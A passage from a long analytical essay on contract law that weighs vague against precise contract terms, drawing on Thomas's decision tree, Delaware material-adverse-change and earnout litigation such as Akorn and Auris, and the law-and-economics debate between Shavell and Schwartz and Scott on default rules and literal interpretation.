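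This is a strong argument against the claim that parties do the calculation, but a weaker one against the claim that they make rough comparisons. A lawyer who can't put a percentage on the chance of a dispute may still know that fired executives sue more often than suppliers argue over notice addresses. Thomas accepts this and relies on it in the method he proposes instead.

### Six questions in place of a sum

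Thomas's method is a decision tree, which he also published as a single page, *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (2023). A lawyer choosing between two versions of a clause answers six questions from the client's point of view and stops as soon as an answer settles the choice.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Would the vague term give the client a material strategic advantage? | Vague | Go to 2 |
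| 2. Would the precise term reveal material confidential information or send a bad signal? | Vague | Go to 3 |
| 3. Would the precise term contain material errors or omissions, or let the other side get around it? | Vague, with precise examples if the later answers favour precision | Go to 4 |
| 4. Would the precise term materially increase the cost of making the contract? | Go to 5 | Precise |
| 5. Is the clause central to what the parties intend to do? | Precise | Go to 6 |
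| 6. Is a dispute over the clause relatively likely? | Precise | Vague |

Thomas gives as one example a clause that lets a company dismiss an executive for "cause" without severance pay. The vague version refers to misconduct, while the precise version lists forbidden acts, including any romantic relationship with a colleague.

The company would normally answer no to question 1, because cause is easier to prove when the contract lists the conduct. It can also answer no to question 2, since such lists are now common and readers can infer little about an employer from them. But the answer to question 3 is yes. Before the #MeToo movement, many companies had not thought to list sexual misconduct, and the next scandal may involve conduct that nobody has listed.

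The company should therefore keep the general word and consider adding examples. Negotiating the examples would take time, so it moves on to question 5. It might consider the clause central because it guides the executive's behaviour. If not, it goes on to question 6 and answers yes, because dismissed executives often sue. The company should ask for "misconduct" followed by a list of examples, and say that the list is not exhaustive.

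An executive who is already dating a colleague would stop at question 1. She should ask for the general word alone, because she could then argue that a consensual relationship isn't misconduct. An executive with no such reason would probably want a complete list with no general word, because anything left off the list wouldn't count against her. Each side can use the tree to work out what to ask for, but the final terms depend on bargaining.

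The answers depend on the setting. If either side can end a consulting contract on 90 days' notice for any reason, a consultant wrongly dismissed for cause loses only 90 days' work. A lawsuit would rarely be worth it, so a vague definition of "cause" will do.

Thomas's tree is much easier to use than Posner's equation, but it is still based on the assumption that precise terms generally cost more to write and less to enforce. Thomas built that assumption into the answers so that the lawyer doesn't have to estimate the costs, which makes his method closer to a simplified version of the theory than to a rejection of it.

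It also has a weakness the full calculation would not have, because a yes to question 1 ends the inquiry even if the vague term is very likely to cause an expensive lawsuit. The executive who is dating a colleague never reaches the question about disputes, so the result depends entirely on how large an advantage she counts as "material".

Thomas tried the tree on clauses about bonuses, dismissal and claims for indemnity, and its results matched published guidance for lawyers. But he supplied the answers himself, and did not compare real contracts written with and without it. He points to other fields where simple rules have done well. In one study, three questions identified which heart patients needed coronary care better than doctors' intuition or a chart of probabilities. Those doctors could soon find out which patients had heart attacks, whereas a lawyer may learn only years later, or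 never, whether a clause was a mistake.

### Copying, haste and lawyers' incentives

Lawyers may copy many vague terms from templates without choosing between a vague and a precise version. For *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts* (2021), Julian Nyarko checked whether about half a million commercial contracts had clauses on how to resolve disputes. A clause naming the court that will hear any lawsuit takes only a sentence to write, but Nyarko found that whether a contract had one depended almost entirely on the template used for the first draft. He found no evidence that lawyers negotiated over including the clause, or that they revised their templates when its advantages and disadvantages changed.

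Nyarko's result is about a missing term rather than a vague one, but a lawyer can copy "reasonable efforts" from a template just as easily. Thomas cites other studies that found inconsistent drafting in public merger agreements and obsolete terms in contracts written by private equity lawyers. These were large deals with expensive advisers, where one would most expect careful drafting.

Copying can still make sense for a client. A firm that wrote each contract from scratch would charge far more, and the parties would lose the benefit of wording others have already used. Some scholars therefore see odd clauses as a normal result of producing contracts in bulk, rather than evidence that lawyers neglect their clients.

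According to Thomas, the most common explanation for the gap between theory and practice is that lawyers do neglect them. But lawyers' incentives could push in either direction. A firm that bills by the hour gains from arguing over every detail, while a lawyer on a fixed fee gains from using the old form. Deal lawyers also seldom hear how their clauses fare in court. Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott interviewed lawyers at large firms over several years and found little sign that those who drafted contracts talked to those who litigated them.

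Haste is easier to reconcile with the cost-balancing theory. Thomas points out that the main front-end cost of a precise term may be delay rather than legal fees. While the lawyers argue, news of an acquisition may leak or a rival bidder may appear. This may be why dealmakers leave out an earnings threshold, since agreeing on the number could take days.

### Litigation as a bond

Claire Hill's explanation is that the parties want disputes to be expensive. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Lawsuit* (2009), which Thomas quotes, she argues that the cost and uncertainty of litigation act as a bond against rushing to court. By signing a vague contract, each side makes it costly for itself to sue and cheaper for the other side, if sued, to bring a claim of its own. Both sides therefore have good reason to settle their differences by talking.

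Suppose a buyer and a supplier disagree over $50,000. If the contract term is precise, a suit might cost $10,000 and have a predictable result, so the buyer's lawyer might file one within a week. If the term is vague and a suit would cost $60,000, the buyer will call the supplier instead.

Hill's bond discourages both good and bad claims, whereas in Choi and Triantis's screening argument, litigation costs ideally stop only the bad ones. Even a buyer whom the supplier has cheated out of 50,000 dollars can't profitably sue, and has to rely on the supplier's wish to keep the relationship. The bond is also weaker for a large company that can easily afford a lawsuit than for a small one that can't.

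Hill adds that asking for too much precision can make a company look likely to sue, and so a less attractive partner. This would explain why negotiators may discuss a point at length and still leave it vague, which they probably don't do to save time.

The survey of 1,786 organisations fits her account, since fewer than about one in 90 significant disputes became formal. But most disputes over precise terms probably settle too. To test the bond explanation, researchers would need to compare how often parties sue over vague and precise terms when similar amounts are at stake.

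### Efficiency without calculation

Defenders of the theory can reply that parties don't need to do the calculation for their contracts to come out roughly as the theory predicts. One of Thomas's own examples supports this. A baseball player catches a fly ball without calculating its path, by running so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, yet a physicist can still predict where he will end up. Similarly, lawyers may follow habits and forms that have survived because they work, without knowing why they work.

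This reply is somewhat persuasive for the Air Force contracts, where the pattern matched the theory whether or not any official did a calculation. But lawyers get much less feedback than the player, who sees at once whether he is running too slowly. If only 2 percent of contracts end in litigation, a lawyer who uses a clause in 50 contracts can expect one lawsuit, perhaps years later and over a different clause. The litigator who handles it may never tell her what went wrong.

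Habit should therefore work best for a party that signs similar contracts repeatedly and soon sees the results, such as the Air Force or a franchisor with thousands of outlets. Habit should work worst for rare, high-stakes events, such as a buyer's attempt to abandon a merger. Nyarko's templates are evidence that bad habits can last even in common contracts if the clause seldom matters.

The best-supported prediction is that parties specify less when the future is more uncertain, which fits both the engine and the gas contracts. Evidence that they specify more when they distrust the other side comes mainly from the engine contracts, which involved two manufacturers. The paving study shows that back-end costs can be large and that contractors factor them into their prices.

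None of these studies tests the predictions specifically about vague wording. They don't show whether parties use more vague terms when arbitration makes disputes cheaper, as Scott and Triantis predict, or whether lawyers write precise terms for the most common situations, as Kaplow's reasoning suggests. They also don't show whether the expense of suing over a material adverse change clause deters sellers with weak cases more than sellers with strong ones.

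## When does a vague term cost more than it saved?

Court records show how much a vague term can cost the parties who litigate over it, which the engine and paving studies could not show. The largest examples come from Delaware, where many big American companies are incorporated. Its Court of Chancery, a business court without juries, has ruled on both material adverse change clauses and efforts clauses.

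### What counts as a material adverse change

In *IBP v. Tyson* (2001), the poultry company Tyson Foods tried to back out of buying IBP, a meatpacker whose earnings had fallen. The judge had to decide what "material" meant, and ruled that Tyson must complete the purchase. Mondaq's *Material Adverse Effect Clauses and Reasonable Best Efforts* explains that under Delaware law "a short-term hiccup in earnings" is not material, because the change has to matter to a reasonable buyer taking a long-term view.

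The chemicals company Hexion announced in June 2008 that it was abandoning its $10.6 billion purchase of Huntsman, according to Adams Drafting's *Some MAC Thoughts on Hexion v. Huntsman*. The deal's material adverse effect clause covered any occurrence "materially adverse to the financial condition, business, or results of operations" of Huntsman, as quoted in Mondaq's *Hexion v. Huntsman*. Hexion asked the court to release it from the deal, or at least to limit its liability to a $325 million termination fee, according to Potter Anderson's *Hexion Specialty Chemicals, Inc. v. Huntsman Corp*.

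On 29 September, less than four months after Hexion sued, the judge ruled after a six-day trial that there had been no material adverse change. He looked for damage to the target's earning power that would last for years rather than months. He also chose how to measure this, using Huntsman's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation instead of its earnings per share. No Delaware court had ever found a material adverse change in a merger, and Project Finance's *Delaware Court Rules No MAE in Hexion/Huntsman Litigation* quotes his remark that this was "not a coincidence".

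The first such finding came in *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018). In April 2017, the German company Fresenius Kabi agreed to buy Akorn, an American generic drug maker, for $4.75 billion. Akorn's business then "fell off a cliff" (quoted in Richards, Layton & Finger, *Akorn, Inc. v. Fresenius Kabi AG*, 2018). New competition hurt Akorn much more than its rivals, so the usual exception for industry-wide problems did not help it. The court held a five-day trial in July 2018 and released Fresenius from the deal on 1 October in a 246-page opinion, which the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the same year.

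These rulings have made the clause much less vague than its wording. A buyer now knows that it must show a decline likely to last for years, though it usually has only a few months of evidence. Shapiro (2021), in *Rethinking MAC Clauses in the Time of Akorn, Boston Scientific, and COVID-19*, argues that the courts' standard before *Akorn* was clearly contrary to what negotiators intended. If so, the parties avoided the work of defining "material" but got a definition they would not have chosen. However, dealmakers could have replaced the wording at any time since 2001, and they have kept it. Either the standard suits them or they are copying a template, as with the dispute clauses Nyarko studied.

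### Haggling around the vague words

Lawyers have been much more willing to change the rest of the definition. Thomas reports in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Mythical Adverse Effect* that the average definition has nearly tripled in length over two decades. It begins with the general words, then lists exceptions, known as carve-outs, and exceptions to those exceptions. Shapiro cites a survey in which 85 percent of deals had a carve-out for changes in the economy, around 80 percent for war or terrorism, and 67 percent for missing earnings or revenue projections.

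Thomas thinks almost all of this bargaining is wasted, because a carve-out matters only if the change was material in the first place, and Delaware courts hardly ever find that it was. When he wrote, five years after *Akorn*, it was still the only Delaware case in which a buyer had proved a material adverse change. He thinks its facts were so extreme that no realistic wording would have changed the result. The bargaining also delays the deal and uses up concessions that a party could have traded for something useful. A list of named risks can even backfire when a court interprets it.

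The vague words at the centre also encourage buyers to make claims they would probably lose in order to get a lower price. Materiality depends on so many facts that a seller can rarely get a weak claim dismissed before trial, and a public accusation damages her company while she waits. The cost of a lawsuit, which discouraged sellers with bad claims in the screening model, here puts pressure on sellers with good ones.

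In 2007, for example, the private equity firm KKR declared a material adverse change in its $8 billion purchase of the stereo maker Harman. Shapiro reports that Harman accepted a much smaller investment instead of contesting the claim. He also cites estimates that parties renegotiate about 11 percent of acquisitions before closing, lowering the price by 15 percent on average.

If both estimates apply to the same deals, the seller of a $1 billion company would lose an average of $16.5 million this way. Some of those renegotiations would have happened without the clause, and the buyer gains whatever the seller loses, so most of this is not a joint cost. But the seller's loss is large compared with a legal bill. Slack and Glasser (2018), in *The Material Adverse Effect Landscape after Akorn v. Fresenius*, expected the *Akorn* ruling to give buyers still more leverage.

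Thomas would have the parties use a standard definition, such as the one in the American Bar Association's model merger agreement, and bargain instead over promises and closing conditions that deal with known risks. *Akorn* offers some support because, according to Potter Anderson's *Akorn, Inc., v. Fresenius Kabi AG, et al*, the court also relied on Akorn's breach of its promise to keep running the business in the ordinary course. A court can decide a case on such a breach alone, but it can't apply a carve-out until it has interpreted the vague words that precede it.

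His argument is weaker on settlement. He holds that the wording of the carve-outs doesn't affect a rational party's incentive to settle. But a seller with an express pandemic exception can probably resist a price cut during a pandemic slightly better than one without, even if neither would need the exception at trial.

### Payments that depend on the buyer's efforts

Disputes over efforts clauses usually take much longer, because no pending merger forces a quick decision. Companies that buy a medical product before it is ready often agree to an earnout, in which they pay part of the price later if the product reaches certain milestones. The buyer controls the product by then and saves money if it fails, so the sellers ask for a promise of "commercially reasonable efforts".

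When Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought the surgical robot maker Auris Health in 2019, it paid $3.4 billion upfront and promised up to $2.35 billion more for ten milestones. It paid none of the additional money. Justice LeGrow (2026), in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, describes how J&J, within days of closing, made Auris's operating-room robot, iPlatform, compete with Verb, a robot J&J was already developing. More than 80 Auris employees left their planned work to prepare for the contest, in which surgeons tried seven difficult procedures on each machine. iPlatform won, but J&J then merged the projects and moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. It abandoned iPlatform by the end of 2021.

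Fortis Advisors sued for Auris's former shareholders in October 2020. The two sides produced over 1.5 million documents and spent 78 days questioning witnesses before a ten-day trial in January 2024. The trial judge held that the contest alone breached the efforts clause and awarded just over $1 billion, including about $61 million for a separate fraud. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the ruling on 12 January 2026. The final judgment two weeks later was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis.

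The part the Supreme Court reversed concerned a precise term. Each regulatory milestone required Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clearance through a route known as 510(k). In August 2019 the agency closed that route to first-generation surgical robots, although J&J could still apply through another. The trial judge treated approval by the other route as sufficient for the first milestone. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the parties had named only 510(k) when they could have added "any successor or alternative pathway". Its reading is close to the literal enforcement that some scholars recommend for commercial contracts.

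The first milestone was worth $400 million, and the trial judge had put its chance of success at 75 percent, so the sellers lost $300 million in damages. They kept $600 million for five later milestones, which were worth $750 million and had an 80 percent chance of success. J&J could still have reached those because iPlatform could have used 510(k) for further procedures once the other route had produced a first approval. In this contract, the precise trigger cost the sellers more than the vague efforts clause did, although they had to litigate for over five years to enforce the efforts clause.

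The Alexion dispute has gone on even longer. In 2018, Alexion bought Syntimmune, which was developing an antibody drug. It agreed to pay $400 million upfront and up to $800 million for eight milestones, as Vice Chancellor Zurn explains. Syntimmune's former shareholders sued in 2020, and Alexion dropped the drug in December 2021, after AstraZeneca had bought Alexion, according to Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca's Alexion loses $130M to Syntimmune shareholders in post-merger payment suit*.

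In September 2024 Zurn awarded the shareholders $130 million for the first milestone, a successful early clinical trial, which Alexion denied having achieved. She also held that ending the programme breached the efforts clause. In June 2025 she set the damages for that breach by weighting each lost payment by its chance of coming due (Goodwin, *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million for Breach*, 2025). Alexion then won about $12 million on a counterclaim over defective drug supplies. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing about how to calculate the interest (Zurn, *Shareholder Representative Services, LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc*, 2026).

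Sellers can also spend years in court and get nothing. Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics in 2010 and promised up to $400 million more if an antibody reached milestones such as regulatory approval, according to Cadwalader's *Delaware Court of Chancery Clarifies “Commercially Reasonable Efforts” in Earn-Out Provisions*. Cephalon stopped developing the antibody for one of the two conditions it was meant to treat. Ception's former shareholders sued in 2018. The trial court ruled in April 2024 that Cephalon had made the required efforts, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld that ruling in a brief order, *Jeff Himawan v. Cephalon, Inc* (2025). In another case, a Delaware judge held in March 2026 that Astellas did not owe $115 million in milestone payments, as Pierson Ferdinand's *Court Of Chancery Rules Astellas Not Obligated To Pay $115 Million* (2026) reports.

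### The buyer's own practice or the industry's

The parties to these deals tried to make "commercially reasonable efforts" less vague by defining it. Lawyers call a definition inward-facing if it compares the buyer's efforts with the buyer's own usual practice, and outward-facing if it compares them with the efforts of similar companies.

The Auris contract had an inward-facing definition, which required J&J to treat the robots as it usually treated "priority medical device products" of similar potential at a similar stage. The only comparable product was Velys, a robot for orthopaedic surgery, which J&J had never put through a contest or merged with another project. LeGrow notes that such a definition typically favours the buyer, but can require a lot of an industry leader if it refers to the company's own priority products.

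The definition also let J&J consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of getting approval and the expected profit. J&J argued that any of these could outweigh the goal of reaching a milestone. The Supreme Court held that the factors gave J&J some discretion in how it treated a priority product, but did not let it stop treating the robots as a priority. So even with a long definition, the parties ended up litigating how its parts fitted together.

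The ten factors did help J&J with Monarch, Auris's other robot. One Monarch milestone depended on a separate device, and a patient had died during a study of it. J&J tried and failed to persuade the FDA that another clinical trial was unnecessary, and it missed the deadline. The trial judge considered this approach flawed but commercially reasonable, because the factors allowed J&J to weigh the device's regulatory position when choosing how to proceed.

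The Cephalon contract compared the buyer with a company of substantially the same resources and expertise. According to Gibson Dunn (2024), the court therefore had to ask whether a reasonable actor in the same circumstances would have continued with the drug. An outward-facing definition, which compares the buyer with other companies, can also end a case early. In *WT Representative v. Philips* (2024), the sellers had to compare Philips with medical device companies of similar size and revenue. Morris James' *Chancery Dismisses Claim for Breach of Commercial Reasonableness Provision* (2025) explains that the court dismissed the claim because the sellers had not made that comparison.

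Each standard creates a different problem of proof. A buyer's usual practice is recorded in its files. A court can order the buyer to produce them, but searching them is expensive. Other companies' decisions about unfinished products are often confidential, so a definition that compares the buyer with other companies may defeat even a valid claim.

### Who can afford to wait

In the earnout disputes, the buyer held the disputed money and the sellers had to sue for it. The buyer could also decide how to treat the product before a court interpreted the efforts clause, just as the buyer in a merger can refuse to close before a court rules on the MAC clause. Either buyer can exploit a vague term, even if it would probably lose at trial, when the other side cannot afford to go to trial.

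Suppose a small company's founder believes the buyer owes her $3 million under an efforts clause. She has a 60 percent chance of winning, but a suit would cost her $2 million. She would lose $200,000 on average by suing, so the buyer can ignore her. If a precise milestone raised her chance of winning to 90 percent and cut the cost to $300,000, she could expect to gain $2.4 million by suing, and the buyer would probably pay. A group of shareholders with $300 million at stake could afford to sue under either clause. The same vague clause therefore protects sellers with small claims the least.

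The sellers of Auris could share the cost of a single lawsuit because Fortis represented all of them. J&J benefited from the delay. In early 2020 it wrote the expected value of the milestones down to zero, which added about $984 million to its reported earnings for the quarter. J&J's finance chief had told the chief executive that merging the two robots looked better financially once he considered what would happen to the contingent payment. The contract specifically prohibited J&J from basing decisions on the cost of the earnout, and this evidence helped show that it had done so.

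Interest can make delay less attractive to the buyer. Syntimmune's former shareholders were entitled to interest on the first milestone payment from October 2022, when it was due. But interest does not help a founder who runs out of money before trial. A weaker seller can reduce this risk by negotiating for more cash at closing in place of a contingent payment, but only if she foresees the problem and has enough bargaining power. A small company with one interested buyer may have neither.

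### Disputes that never reach a court

These cases are a poor guide to the average cost of a vague term. Selendy Gay describes the Auris award as the largest of its kind in Delaware's history. Nobody sues over an efforts clause that the buyer has honoured, and Quinn Emanuel, a law firm, says parties often settle efforts disputes privately. Parties are also more likely to go to trial when they strongly disagree about who would win, so judges see unusually many difficult cases.

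If a trial over an efforts clause cost the two sides $40 million, and only one contract in 500 led to such a trial, the average cost would be $80,000 per contract. A few weeks of negotiation between senior lawyers could easily cost more. Anyone who looked only at the contracts that went to trial would conclude that the parties should have spent far more on drafting.

Private settlements also have costs, and court records omit most of them, such as the price cuts that sellers accept after a doubtful material adverse change claim or the payments that a founder gives up because she cannot afford to sue. The records also omit cases where parties quietly accepted a bad result under a precise term. They therefore overstate how often vague terms lead to litigation, but may understate what those terms cost the weaker party.

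### When precision was the better choice

High stakes justify more drafting only if a dispute is reasonably likely, and the same was true of the supply company's page of exact duties. Earnouts are more likely than most clauses to cause a dispute, because the buyer avoids a payment if the product narrowly misses its milestone.

The precise term must also be tied to something easy to prove and hard to manipulate. Before signing, Auris had worried that J&J would treat Verb as a rival to iPlatform. One sentence barring a contest between the two would have covered conduct that the trial judge considered a breach by itself, and proving a violation would have required very little evidence. J&J might have refused to sign, or it might have found another way to neglect iPlatform. Auris would therefore still have needed the general clause, but it could also have specified the danger it had already identified.

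A minimum budget is another proxy that is easy to verify. In an earlier case LeGrow describes, *Airborne Health v. Squid Soap*, the seller of a soap business complained that the buyer had failed to spend at least $1 million on marketing. The court refused to add that obligation because the parties could easily have written it themselves. Spending is an imperfect measure of effort, since a buyer can waste a marketing budget, but a written minimum would have given the seller a much simpler case. No such number measures the health of a whole company well enough to replace a MAC clause, though a buyer worried about one large customer could make keeping that customer a condition of closing.

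Precision is also more valuable when the other side has a reputation for exploiting open terms, as the Air Force seems to have recognised when it fixed prices more firmly with the more litigious engine maker. Precise terms offer less protection against a party that hides information. One of Auris's milestones paid $100 million for a specific clearance. J&J's chief executive told Auris that this clearance was almost certain, but did not mention the patient's death in the device study or the FDA investigation that followed. The milestone was clear, but Auris had accepted it in place of more cash at closing without knowing how unlikely the payment had become.

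## What does it cost to force parties to specify?

Parties who regret leaving a term open might have been better off if the law had made them specify more before signing. Courts and lawmakers press parties to do this in several ways, hoping to lower the back-end cost in Posner's equation by more than they raise the front-end cost.

The bluntest way for courts to make parties specify terms is to refuse to enforce an agreement that is too indefinite. Suppose a lease lets a tenant renew for five years "at a rent to be agreed", and the landlord then demands triple the old rent. Under the traditional common-law rule, a court will not choose a rent for them, so the tenant has no right to renew. This gives future tenants a good reason to insist on a figure or a formula.

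Courts can also enforce the words literally. In *Columbia Nitrogen v. Royster* (1971), a contract set a "Minimum Tonnage Per Year" of 31,000 tons and the buyer took less. According to *Contract Theory and the Limits of Contract Law* (Schwartz and Scott 2003), the court let the buyer present evidence that people in the trade treated such minimums as mere projections. A court that read the contract literally would have held the buyer to 31,000 tons, and later buyers would have learned to write "projected" if that was what they meant.

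Penalty defaults give a silent party a term it dislikes. The standard example is the 1854 English case *Hadley v. Baxendale*. A carrier was late delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court denied the owners their lost profits because the carrier had no notice of this unusual loss. A shipper who would suffer badly from a delay now has to say so before the goods leave in order to recover such losses.

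### Why lawmakers might choose an unwelcome default

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner, who introduced the term "penalty default" in 1989, gave two reasons for using one. First, an informed party may strategically keep quiet about something important because revealing it would raise the price. In that case, the default should work against the informed party. Second, both parties may leave a gap for a court, which taxpayers subsidise, to fill. This reason applies when specifying the term in advance would cost the parties less than working it out later would cost the court.

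An invented example shows how much the information can be worth. Of 1,000 shippers, a late delivery would cost 900 of them $500 each and the other 100 $10,000 each. One delivery in ten is late, but a carrier can reduce that to one in fifty by spending $300. Adding a liability clause costs a shipper $100, and competition keeps carriers' charges equal to their expected costs.

If carriers are liable for every loss by default, they add 145 dollars to each bill to cover the average risk. A high-loss shipper who disclosed her risk would pay 500 dollars for careful delivery and the remaining risk, so she doesn't disclose it. An ordinary shipper could save 95 dollars by limiting the carrier's liability, but the clause would cost him 100 dollars. Since neither shipper reveals their risk, every package gets the same ordinary care.

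Now suppose the default limits liability to 500 dollars. A high-loss shipper who stays silent pays 50 dollars and bears an average uninsured loss of 950, so she would rather pay 600, including the cost of the clause, for careful delivery. The unwelcome default saves 400 dollars on each of these shipments, or 40,000 in total.

The result changes if a clause costs 90 dollars instead of 100. Ordinary shippers would then limit liability themselves under the full-liability default, and carriers could infer that anyone who had not done so was a high-loss customer. Carriers would learn who the high-loss customers were under either default, but full liability would require 900 clauses and limited liability only 100. Ayres (2002) acknowledges that in his model with Gertner, the best rule can depend on subtle differences in contracting costs. A legislature is unlikely to know those costs so precisely.

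Cohen compares a badly drafted contract to an accident that one of the parties could have prevented. A court that always rescues careless drafters encourages carelessness, but some accidents cost more to prevent than the damage they cause. He concludes that pressing parties to write more detailed contracts makes sense if at least one of them could have drafted the term cheaply, a misinterpretation would be expensive, and the court can recognise these situations.

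### What a court can add to the words

Shavell, in *On the Writing and the Interpretation of Contracts* (2006), models the choice between writing more and relying on a court. In his model, two parties face a list of possible contingencies, and each term they write costs the same amount. He treats interpretation as a function that turns the written contract into the one the court enforces. The parties know this function when they write, and choose the contract that maximises

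$$\sum_i p_i\,x(h_i,a_i)\;-\;\alpha z$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of contingency $h_i$, and $a_i$ is what the court will require if $h_i$ happens. $x$ is the parties' joint payoff, $z$ is the number of written terms, and $\alpha$ is the cost of writing each term.

In one of Shavell's numerical examples, a seller can use several materials. Material D is worth 22 to the two parties in normal conditions and 8 if a problem arises, while material C is worth 18 and 12. Conditions are normal 80 percent of the time, and each term costs 2.

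A contract that specifies D normally and C when there is a problem has two terms and is worth 16 after writing costs. A contract that always requires D has one term and is worth 17.2. The parties therefore write "D", although they would prefer C when there is a problem. If the court knew this and substituted C in that case, the same contract would be worth 18.

In Shavell's example, a homeowner orders an oak kitchen floor without specifying any exceptions. Three percent of the time, something will happen that makes her prefer another wood, such as a shortage that delays the oak by six months. A court could still infer from the word "oak" that she would probably accept maple but not tile. She could add an exception for long delays, but that would not cover an insect pest or the discovery of a cheaper wood that looks the same.

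Suppose negotiating an exception for all these events would cost her 100 dollars, and being stuck with oak when one of them occurred would cost her 2,000 dollars. Her average loss is 60 dollars, so she won't write the exception even if the court enforces "oak" literally. If being stuck with oak would cost 5,000 dollars, her average loss is 150 dollars, and she will pay the 100 to negotiate the exception. A court that correctly substitutes maple saves her 60 dollars in the first case and 100 in the second.

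Shavell proves that some method of interpretation is always better than literal enforcement in his model. A court can take any term that one pair of parties would write under literal enforcement and supply it to contracts that say nothing on the point, while still enforcing all written terms exactly. The pair can then leave the term out, get the same result and save the cost of writing it. Everyone else can write the same contract as before, so nobody is worse off.

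The proof assumes that interpretation costs nothing, and Shavell acknowledges in a footnote that literal enforcement might be better if it does cost something. The model also assumes that both parties are equally informed and know how the court will interpret their words.

Shavell would let parties attach an "I really mean it" option to a term, which tells the court to enforce it exactly as written. In the model, this option costs almost nothing and protects unusual parties, such as a homeowner who wants oak however long it takes, from an interpretation that suits most others. He warns that it could hurt people who don't understand what they are giving up, such as borrowers who underestimate how far an uncapped mortgage rate could rise. He also reports that, in practice, courts limit the parties' power to opt out of interpretation.

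In an extension of Shavell's model, the parties can present outside evidence that shows the court exactly what they would have wanted. If writing a term costs $500 and presenting the evidence costs $10,000, they should never write a specific term for a contingency with a probability of 5 percent or less. A court that refused to hear the evidence would force them either to write such terms or to accept a worse outcome. Shavell thinks the parties should decide whether the court hears outside evidence, because a court cannot tell how much they would lose without it.

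### When most people have to write the term

Shavell also shows how the choice of default affects the total cost of drafting. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pairs of parties want term A, the other 100 want term B, and writing either term costs a pair $500. Suppose also that getting the wrong term would cost any pair more than that. If courts read silence as A, the 100 pairs who want B must write it, at a total cost of $50,000. If courts read silence as B, the 900 pairs who want A must write it, at a total cost of $450,000.

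A lawmaker who chooses B to make the majority speak therefore needs to gain information worth at least the extra $400,000, or $500 for each additional clause. In this example the lawmaker gains none, because under either default everyone gets the term they want and each contract shows which group the pair belongs to. The shipping default was worthwhile because the high-loss shippers would otherwise have stayed silent, and because only 100 people had to speak.

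A court may never notice that it has chosen the expensive default. If silence means B, only pairs who want B stay silent, so the court gives the right answer in every case it sees. Pairs who want A pay the 450,000 dollars in legal fees to write A into their contracts, and the court doesn't see those bills.

When writing a term is too expensive, the majority's preference is not always the best default. Suppose 900 pairs of parties want term A and 100 want term B, and the wrong term would cost each A pair an average of 20 dollars and each B pair an average of 300. Suppose also that no pair would pay the 500 dollars it takes to write its own term. Reading silence as A then costs the B pairs 30,000 dollars in total, while reading it as B costs the A pairs only 18,000.

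### The case for literal enforcement

Schwartz and Scott think firms usually want courts to stick to the text of their contracts. They limit this claim to contracts between firms that should know how to make contracts, such as corporations with at least five employees and professional partnerships. On their view, judges would read the contract with a dictionary and an account of what the parties did. They would normally exclude earlier drafts, testimony about the negotiations and evidence of trade custom.

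The argument is that courts err in both directions and the errors cancel out on average. Suppose a buyer and a seller disagree about how thoroughly the seller should have prepared some machines, and the correct award is 200,000 dollars. A judge who reads only the contract is equally likely to award 100,000 or 300,000. A full trial would produce the correct award but cost each side another 50,000. A buyer who cares only about averages would therefore prefer the judge who reads only the contract, expecting 200,000 rather than the 150,000 left after a full trial. Over half of the contract cases tried in federal courts go to juries, which adds to the expense of admitting more evidence.

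Schwartz and Scott make an exception for a firm whose survival depends on one contract, since it can't rely on a later mistake in its favour. Accuracy also matters more when a small error has a large effect. Under American sales law, a buyer can generally reject goods that fall even slightly short of the contract. If a court wrongly sets the required quality too high, the seller may have to renegotiate, but she gains nothing if it sets the requirement too low. They write her expected payment as

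$$\beta k+(1-\beta)\left(\tfrac{2}{3}k+\tfrac{1}{3}r\right)$$

where $k$ is the price, $r$ is what she would get by renegotiating, and $\beta$ is the chance that the court is certain to find the right answer. Otherwise the court sets the quality too high one time in three. With a price of 90,000 dollars and a renegotiated payment of 60,000, she expects 85,000 if $\beta$ is 0.5 and 89,000 if it is 0.9. More evidence is worth admitting only if the extra accuracy justifies the cost. Schwartz and Scott expect that it usually won't, because many sellers can resell their goods and most evidence improves accuracy only slightly.

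They are just as doubtful about courts and lawmakers filling gaps. A good default rule has to be simple, cover few contingencies and suit many different firms. Even a simple rule, such as one excusing a seller whose factory burns down, would have to be joined by similar rules for floods, shortages, new regulations and partial losses. The organisations that draft American commercial law rely largely on professors and private lawyers working part-time, who cannot write separate rules for every industry, so they resort to vague standards such as excusing performance that has become "impracticable".

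Firms often reject these standards because they need clearer guidance and don't trust each other to use them honestly. A buyer may, for example, claim that goods are unsuitable because the market price has fallen. Sellers of complex products routinely replace the law's vague promise of merchantable quality with their own detailed warranties. Many contracts also list the events that excuse performance. Michelangelo's contract for fifteen marble statues suspended his deadline if he fell ill, or if war or a diversion of the River Arno held up the marble.

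A vague default can force parties to draft just as a harsh one can. Schwartz and Scott quote an English lawyer who blamed the courts' excuse doctrine for a substantial increase in transaction costs, because parties had to write their own rules to avoid it. They also argue that if a contract lacks a phrase like "reasonable price", a court should usually assume the parties rejected it, since they could easily have included it. This argument is less convincing for parties who copied a template or never considered the point.

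Schwartz and Scott's conclusion conflicts with Shavell's mainly because they count the cost of interpretation. But they do not estimate the cost of clear drafting. A court that reads contracts literally will be right on average only if the parties have drafted clearly enough, and drafting that clearly may be expensive for a small firm. Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2014), in *Text and Context*, point out that supporters of literal interpretation have in mind contracts that legally sophisticated parties have written for their own deal.

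Both sides would let the parties choose how a court reads their contract. Shavell would have courts interpret unless the parties opt out, while Schwartz and Scott would have them read narrowly unless the parties ask for a broader reading. As with terms A and B, the better default depends partly on how many firms want each approach and what it costs them to switch. Schwartz and Sepe (2026) go further on party choice and propose repealing many of the mandatory rules that limit what sophisticated firms can put in their contracts, or turning those rules into defaults.

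### Triantis's reply

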